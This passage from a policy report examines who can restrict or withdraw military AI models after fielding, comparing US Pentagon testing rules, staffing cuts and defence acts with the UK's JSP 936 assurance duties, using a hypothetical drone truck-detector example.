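If analysts labeled a month of video from the forest and found that the drone's model now misses a third of the trucks, six officials could act on the finding.

| Official | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Order a retest, have the model retrained or supply an earlier version | The work uses up the manager's own budget and schedule |
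| Acquisition executive | Stop purchases or releases, move money to a repair or cancel the programme | After full production, only software-pathway programmes have a set date for review |
| Service test agency | Run a follow-on test and report whether the system still works | It needs money and a unit to test with, and can only recommend |
| AI office (CDAO) | Write standards, help assess major AI systems and advise on commercial models | No statute lets it order a service to stop using a system |
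| Security authorising official | Withdraw permission to run on a network | The decision is about security, and an inaccurate model can be perfectly secure |
| Field commander | Stop using the model, restrict it to certain terrain or order a second check | The order covers only the commander's own units |

The security official has the quickest formal way to remove software from every unit at once, but is supposed to use it against a different kind of danger. The field commander can act within minutes and knows what the unit would use instead, but may never see the analysts' result. The commander's order to one battalion also doesn't apply to another flying the same model over a different forest. The Secretary of Defense can overrule all six, but can't personally follow the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February 2026.

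All six could also do their jobs properly while the drones kept flying with the faulty model. The test agency might recommend a retest, the programme manager might schedule retraining for the next quarter, and the acquisition executive might wait for the yearly review. None of them would be breaking a rule, because no rule requires any of them to decide by a given date whether the unit may keep using the model.

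### Autonomous weapons that change through learning

The rules are firmer for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review most new weapons of this kind before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

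Under the January 2023 version, changes made after the initial operational test require new verification and testing. Testers begin with regression tests, automated where possible, to check that the safety features still work. The requirement covers changes made through machine learning, so a weapon that altered its behaviour by learning from new data would need retesting even if no engineer had changed the code. A weapon may also need a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved.

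This list covers a move from desert to forest as well as a retrained model. It makes continuous learning in combat nearly impossible to approve. If a weapon updates itself every day and a retest takes three weeks, the results will apply to a version 21 updates old. To comply, a programme will have to freeze the model in service and release updates in tested batches, as the drone model's developers do each month.

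The drone is outside the directive because it is unarmed and a soldier reviews its marks. Software that only proposes targets to officers, as Maven does, avoids the senior review for the same reason. If engineers connected the drone's model to a munition that attacked marked trucks without human approval, the combined system would come under the directive, even though the model's accuracy would be unchanged.

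The directive is departmental policy, so the Secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of making any change.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO audited the results between January and June 2026. The authorised civilian posts in GAO's table total 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

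Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a higher starting count than GAO's, with 126 posts before the order, 106 of them filled. GAO's table may omit some of the directorates that the order abolished. Both sources report that 30 posts were left, so the cut was about two thirds by GAO's count and about three quarters by Breaking Defense's.

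By January 2026 the cyber assessment programme had regained nine of its ten posts, but the group that covers land and expeditionary warfare had only five of its former 19.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about three before the staff cut (265/89) to nearly four in January 2026 (173/45).

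POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* gives a different count, a drop from 251 to 152, perhaps because it compares lists from different dates. One programme removed was the Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes the Army's new XM7 rifle. Congress created the office partly because soldiers in Vietnam died with jammed M16 rifles that had not been properly tested.

In his memorandum, Hegseth called the lost functions "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and said they affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He projected savings of $300 million a year. The officials who spoke to CNN said the office is not redundant because no one else independently audits equipment across all the services.

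GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The officers were judging this risk just after their colleagues had lost their jobs, and GAO didn't identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed. Such a fault would be hard to find so soon, though, because the people who might have looked for it have left.

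Hegseth's order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and action officers had no access to it for about two months. Evaluators need earlier results to update their judgement of a fielded system, and the National Research Council's panel asked for a shared archive in 1998 for much the same reason. GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

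The order also abolished the office's senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general. An office that can only advise depends heavily on whether programme leaders will listen to it. According to Military Times, the current director is trying to restore supervisory deputies, though at a lower grade.

### The reports taken offline

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports were now on a secure network for authorised staff (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*).

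The worry about combining facts is reasonable, because a language model can read 25 years of reports in minutes and list every condition in which a radar or a fighter has struggled. But the removal did little to prevent this. POGO found that the files were still on the same website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, and it published the links. Foreign intelligence services had also had up to 25 years to save copies, so the measure would protect future findings better than past ones.

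The critics also have a strong legal argument. Section 139 requires an unclassified version of the annual report for Congress, with no controls on its distribution. POGO points to a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain by 26 August what analysis lay behind the removal and the staff cuts. According to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), they regard the public reports as a way to make sure critical faults are fixed.

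Publicity matters more for a fielded system than for a new one, because the office can only persuade once full production begins. A finding that Congress, journalists and allied buyers can read is harder to ignore than one on a restricted network. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional and GAO analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost much of their value because recent editions no longer made clear which weapons were failing. If he is right, putting the reports back online would restore only part of the public pressure.

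### The November 2025 overhaul

In November 2025 Hegseth ordered an overhaul of the acquisition system. Portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a group of related programmes, would replace the programme executive officers who had supervised programme managers. He called speed to delivery the system's "organizing principle" and told an audience at the National War College: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

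Accepting more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk makes sense when the first means wasted money and the second means troops going without equipment they need. The risk of an untested fault is harder to classify, because the buyer accepts it to save time and the crew is then exposed to it. The new executives could be well placed to respond to problems reported from the field, since each can shift money between related programmes. But they will be slower to restrict a system if their superiors judge them mainly on how quickly they deliver it.

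### The fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress responded to both changes in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its statutory work and allows the office to hire federally funded research centres again, but it doesn't reverse the staff cuts. Until the end of September 2027, the Secretary must send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before closing or weakening any of seven test organisations and programmes, including the Cyber Assessment Program. The notes to section 139 in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* list all seven.

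The act doesn't define how much money is enough. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration proposed cutting the office's funds by two thirds in its next budget. The Secretary can argue that a smaller office needs less money, and only Congress can effectively challenge that.

Another amendment requires the director to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A director could cite this requirement to demand earlier and more useful tests, but a secretary who had made speed the main objective could also cite it to oppose a test that would delay a delivery.

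Section 218 of the act creates an alternative pathway for testing. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology* says the pathway is meant to serve "new warfighting capabilities". War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, notes that certain software and fast-moving programmes can get access to the pathway but are not guaranteed it. The next section of the act names three efforts the testing office must assess in every annual report: the command network for homeland missile defence, the Joint Fires Network and a programme to modernise encryption. If the Pentagon manages any of them under its software pathway, the office must use the alternative testing pathway to assess it.

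This could help continuous evaluation, because the traditional sequence leads up to a production decision that software doesn't have. But a programme might choose the alternative to avoid a hard test, and action officers already suspect the services of using the middle-tier pathway this way. The annual assessments are a partial safeguard for the three named efforts, because they continue whether or not anyone has a decision to make.

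Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA orders the Secretary to set up a team under the head of the CDAO to write a standard way of assessing the department's AI models. AGORA's archive copy, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), gives the deadlines.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary names organisations to lead on each area of AI use |
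| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems with it |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes and a successor takes over its duties |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and "time periods for validating artificial intelligence models". The last phrase could equally mean how long a validation remains valid or how long testers have to complete one. If the team adopts the first reading, the Pentagon could have something like the expiry dates in Srivastava's register.

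The section has two weaknesses as a basis for evaluation after fielding. First, it requires only one assessment of each major system. If assessors finished with the drone's model in December 2027, developers would replace the assessed version a month later. Second, a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, so the drone's model might not qualify. A targeting model used by 400 analysts would not qualify, even if its mistakes could kill many people.

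The team's membership is also unbalanced. The law names the services' AI, information and acquisition officials and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, but not the operational testing office, though the Secretary may add it. The team's purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement", and its head runs the office that must make new models deployable within 30 days. The team has no power to restrict a system that performs badly. The standard test methods due under NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, could fill some of the gaps in method but could not give the team that power.

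### The fiscal 2027 bills

The next defence act was still a bill in early December 2026, so none of the following proposals was law. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed on 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers.

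Two sections of the House version address subjects from GAO's audit. According to the contents list on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, one covers the testing office's deputy directors and the other covers a repository for test data with regional test hubs. The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, would run the repository and hubs. The Senate version, also on Bill Sponsor, has a section on "improving the requirement" for the alternative testing pathway, which Congress created a year earlier.

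A less noticed House proposal to expand monitoring of weapon platforms may matter more for fielded systems. The fiscal 2026 act started a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring, mainly for cybersecurity and maintenance. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee would add at least three platforms, extend the demonstration to September 2028 and test feeding the data into command, logistics and maintenance systems. Such recorders could have logged the F-35 resets that pilots left out of their reports. They would not supply ground truth, and the draft's summary includes no provision for sending the data to operational testers.

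### Whether someone should have a standing power to withdraw

More legal power would not have helped in some of the earlier cases. The Patriot project office could have told crews in 1991 to restart their computers regularly, but nobody had a duty to work out how often. The Navy was likewise free to study the wind error in its Joint Standoff Weapon. Continuous evaluation first needs a duty to reach a decision within a set time when evidence of a serious decline arrives.

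A duty on the programme manager alone would be weak, since the manager pays for the retest and answers for the delay. Someone outside the programme therefore needs the power to restrict the system if the manager doesn't act. Military aviation offers a precedent. In December 2023 the US services grounded all their V-22 Ospreys after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen, and let them fly again three months later under new restrictions. The services didn't first have to prove that every Osprey was unsafe, because the authorities that clear aircraft to fly can withdraw or narrow that clearance while engineers look for the cause.

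There are good objections to copying this for AI. Grounding a transport aircraft in peacetime costs money and interrupts training, but switching off a truck detector in the middle of a battle may leave soldiers worse off than a poor detector would. An official in Washington can't easily judge whether it will. False alarms would also be common. With the monthly check described earlier, a sound model has about a 4 per cent chance of failing by luck, so checking all 378 AI uses would produce about 15 false alarms a month. An alarm should therefore set a deadline for deciding whether to withdraw the system, instead of withdrawing it automatically.

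The threat of withdrawal might also discourage data collection, because a manager whose system can be withdrawn over a bad score has a reason to want fewer scores. Approval should therefore lapse when recent data are missing as well as when they are bad, so that programmes gain nothing by failing to collect data.

None of the existing offices is ideally suited to decide whether a fielded system stays in service. The operational testing office is independent and has the right to see the data, but it had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026 and no staff in the units. If it also made this decision, it would have an interest in defending its earlier verdicts. The AI office and the acquisition executives are under orders to deliver quickly.

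The best arrangement is probably an authority in each service, separate from the programmes, that clears AI models for stated uses and places, as aviation authorities clear aircraft. A field commander could override a restriction for a fixed number of days if they recorded the reason. The operational testing office could demand a decision from the authority and would tell Congress if none came. Congress would have to put the core of this arrangement into law, because the Pentagon's waiver board can set aside departmental rules.

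Under such a system, the drone's model would be cleared only for the desert. When the unit moved north in May, the marks would switch off unless the authority extended the clearance or the commander overrode the restriction for, say, 14 days. In that time the unit could park 45 friendly trucks among the trees and fly over them. If the model found at least 44, the authority would have reasonable grounds to extend the clearance. If it found 30, the unit and all others flying that model over forest would go back to plain video.

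## The United Kingdom and allies: assurance through service life

British defence policy already imposes a kind of continuing duty that American rules lack. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, requires risk owners to keep judging, for as long as an AI system is in use, whether there is enough evidence to rely on it. Risk owners are the officials or commanders who answer for the harm a system might do.

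### Duties from planning to service

JSP 936 binds all Ministry of Defence staff who develop or use AI. It covers software that detects objects in drone video, and it also covers large language models, which the Pentagon's 2024 manual leaves out. It exempts search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools.

| Stage | Main compulsory duties |
|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the ethical risks and identify who is responsible |
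| Requirements | Define the operating conditions and performance targets, and look for new hazards |
| Development | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification |
| Verification | Show that the system works across its operating conditions and behaves safely outside them |
| Transfer to users | Make sure the receiving organisation understands and accepts the risk |
| Service | Monitor the system's performance and its surroundings |
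| Modification | Test both old and new behaviour after an update |

The monitoring duty would cover the drone unit's move to the forest. Testers would have approved the model for an "operational design domain", the conditions in which they had shown it performed acceptably. The ministry must check that the system is still operating within those conditions, so it would have to take the trees and snow into account even though nobody had changed the model.

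A material change in a project's scope or outputs also requires a new ethical risk assessment. A new use requires reassessing how people control the system and who is accountable. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the risk owner must have enough information about its known errors and weaknesses. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The Pentagon's manual calls for retest triggers but does not require such a withdrawal.

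The directive gives projects some latitude in how they meet these duties. It requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate" but lets each project decide what rate is appropriate. It sets no minimum performance level or review deadline. Teams that can't comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note calls the directive in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

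### Systems that learn in service

JSP 936 doesn't ban systems that learn while troops use them. Plans for such a system should set out how the project will control the learning and maintain confidence in the results. After an update, testers must check that the model hasn't lost an old skill while learning a new one. The drone's February model, which began to miss trucks under camouflage nets, had this fault.

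A model that updated itself every night would need these checks every night. Richard and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the work. Engineers can freeze the parts of a system that choose its actions and let only designated parts adapt, or officials can approve a limited range of changes in advance.

For example, officials could let the drone adjust its confidence threshold, the score above which it marks an object, anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose that on the test recordings the model finds 93 per cent of trucks at 0.5 and 88 per cent at 0.7. Raising the threshold can only remove marks, so the model will find between 88 and 93 per cent of those trucks at every setting in between. Retraining can change the model's answer on any picture, so officials could not work out a retrained model's results from those two measurements.

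### Who signs

The level of approval depends on the risk. Uses rated "critical" go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Those rated "major" go to a department-wide body. The armed service or other organisation concerned can approve those rated "moderate" or "minor".

Officials must rate the residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the drone's false marks would cause one wrong strike in 1,000 missions if nobody checked them, and officers catch nine in ten of the false marks they check. If officers check every mark, the residual risk is one wrong strike in 10,000 missions. If they later check only half the marks, they will catch 45 per cent of the false ones, and the risk will be five and a half times the figure that officials approved. Nobody would know that the approval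 was out of date unless someone measured how often officers check.

Each organisation must also name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. These officers make sure that their organisations have suitable processes, but they are not responsible for assuring individual systems or using them in operations. The yearly statement therefore covers how an organisation manages AI, but not whether the drone's model still finds trucks. The risk owner, usually at a local level, makes that judgement.

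### Claims, evidence and argument

British practice uses an assurance case to show a risk owner what an approval depends on. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument explains why evidence gathered in one set of conditions supports a claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents, because a programme can have clear claims and plenty of test data without a good reason to think the data support the claims.

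A safety case has the same structure but deals only with safety. Under the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, it must show that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and the people responsible must update it when the use or environment changes. The standard defines safety as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". JSP 936 requires projects to include the risks from AI in the safety case for the wider system, such as the whole drone. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar approach for the Pentagon, with a phase called "maintain assurance" that continues throughout operations.

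Here is a small assurance case for the reconnaissance drone, with invented evidence. Its overall claim is that soldiers can rely on the model's marks when they search for trucks.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | After the move to the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 85% of trucks | It found 360 of 400 in January | The test range resembles the unit's area | Unsupported |
| Soldiers reject most false marks | They rejected 46 of 50 in a trial | Crews in service have similar training and views of the ground | Doubtful |
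| Marks arrive within two seconds | 1,000 timed transmissions | The radio works in similar conditions | Needs a new check |
| Crews will learn of a change in conditions | An alarm detected all ten changes in a trial | Changes in service will resemble those ten | Supported if snow and forest were among the ten |

The evidence for the first claim hasn't changed, but its argument is now false because the test range no longer resembles the area where the unit flies. The claim may still be true, but it is now unsupported, and so is the overall claim that depends on it.

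Suppose the unit now parks 60 trucks in the forest and the model finds 39, or 65 per cent. Even allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably below 76 per cent, so the first claim is false in the forest. The risk owner could switch off the marks or try to justify a narrower use, in which soldiers search the whole picture themselves and treat the marks as extra help.

In the same trial, soldiers searching without the marks find 42 of the 60 trucks. If the model found 12 of the 18 trucks that the soldiers missed, the two together would have found 54, or 90 per cent. But branches may hide the same trucks from both. If the model found only 4 of those 18, the combined total would be 46, or 77 per cent. The model's total of 39 and the soldiers' total of 42 are the same in both cases, so the unit needs evidence about which trucks each one missed to support the new argument. Even 54 out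 of 60 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 80 per cent. The unit would also have to show that soldiers search just as carefully with the marks on.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review for the government and published it in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

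The Nimrod had a safety case that should have identified this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for the ministry's Nimrod project team, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", yet the project team accepted the work.

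A long record without an accident is weak evidence that a rare accident won't happen. By the rule of three, even 30,000 flights without such a fire would rule out only a risk above one in 10,000 flights. The safety case was supposed to identify dangers that the flight record couldn't show, but the people who prepared it let their confidence in that record shape the analysis.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people close to the aircraft. He also called for a strong, independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Its rules make named duty-holders at several levels of command personally accountable for risks to life from flying. Under JSP 936, an organisation's duty-holders should be involved when it appoints its Responsible AI Senior Officer.

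An AI assurance case could become mere paperwork too. A contractor might copy the argument for a new model from the old one, and a busy risk owner might accept it because every box contained some evidence. Outside auditors would help only up to a point. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that workshop participants struggled to define objective criteria for an acceptable case. Without such criteria, different auditors could reach different verdicts on the same case. One safeguard is to state beforehand which result would defeat each claim. The drone's case could require the unit to switch off the marks if the model found fewer than 51 of 60 trucks in any new terrain.

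### From policy to contracts

In its 2025 report, the ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". The law firm Burges Salmon says a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre now gives practitioners more detailed advice, organised around a system's life cycle.

In CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, Di Cooke finds that JSP 936's monitoring requirements have not yet become concrete terms in supplier contracts, which too often treat upkeep after delivery as an optional extra. This gap has mattered more since April 2026, when the ministry opened a three-month fast track for buying software and AI. Larger contracts had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award.

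Cooke proposes that contracts include money for monitoring and retraining, list the events that prompt a retraining decision, and name who makes it. The events would include falling performance, incident reports from operators and a significant change in surroundings. Cooke would give routine decisions to the Responsible AI Senior Officer. But the ministry describes that role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", so it would have to change the role or choose someone closer to the system.

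Cooke also wants a quicker approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of terrain. The drone's February update would probably qualify even though it introduced a fault, so the quicker route would still need the tests of old behaviour that JSP 936 requires.

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated on 30 January 2026, calls for "lifelong" evaluation and describes testing during training, exercises and operations as underused. It proposes combining data from onboard systems with objective evidence from test equipment that travels with the troops. Such equipment could supply the ground truth that a drone's own records lack.

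The guidance sets out non-binding aims. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Test and Evaluation* page describes its initiatives as "without prejudice or commitment". A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* gives the early 2030s as the target for the shared technology and contracts, and makes future funding depend on a later investment plan.

### NATO, Australia and AUKUS

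Britain's allies have published more principles than binding rules on testing military AI. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to test and assure AI throughout its life and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each member has to turn these commitments into its own rules. According to JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard, which could make the commitments more specific. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) offers practical advice to military users but states that it does not represent NATO policy.

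The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Test and Evaluation Strategy*, launched in September 2021, sets out a vision for 2030 and covers systems from first concept through service to disposal. A later Australian defence policy on AI makes test and evaluation a key control but doesn't explain how to test military AI.

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, held a trial in England in 2023 in which the three countries retrained AI models while drones were in flight and exchanged models with one another. The trial demonstrated this capability but did not set a standard for evaluating such models in service.

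JSP 936 requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to be satisfied that a foreign model meets British policy before British forces use it, even if they intend to train it further. An American test report could supply evidence, but a British official would still have to accept the model.

### Duty-holders and the production gate

American law is strongest at the full-production decision, which can't be made until the independent testers have reported. The British duty to assure a system continues through service, but the risk owners who hold it are less independent than the American testers, because they usually belong to the organisation that wants to use the system. JSP 936 doesn't require a report to Parliament on each system, and because it is ministry policy, the ministry can rewrite it without new legislation.

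The British rule would be more useful to the drone unit. The army made the production decision long before the unit moved to the forest, but a risk owner would still have to judge whether the evidence covered the new terrain. The American rule would be more useful before the army bought thousands of drones, when an unfavourable report could still affect the purchase.

There is little public evidence on whether a production gate or a continuing duty works better. The F-35 showed that a production gate can come too late to matter. The Nimrod's safety case shows that a continuing duty can also fail, although that case predates the present duty-holder system. JSP 936 is only two years old, and the ministry's 2025 report assesses how well organisations have prepared rather than the performance of their AI systems.

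A useful comparison would measure the time from the first recorded sign of a fault to an order that protects the troops. In 1991 the Patriot project office took ten days to send crews even a vague warning about the clock error. If both countries published these times for their AI systems, along with the number of systems they had restricted or withdrawn, outsiders could begin to judge which arrangement leads to quicker action.
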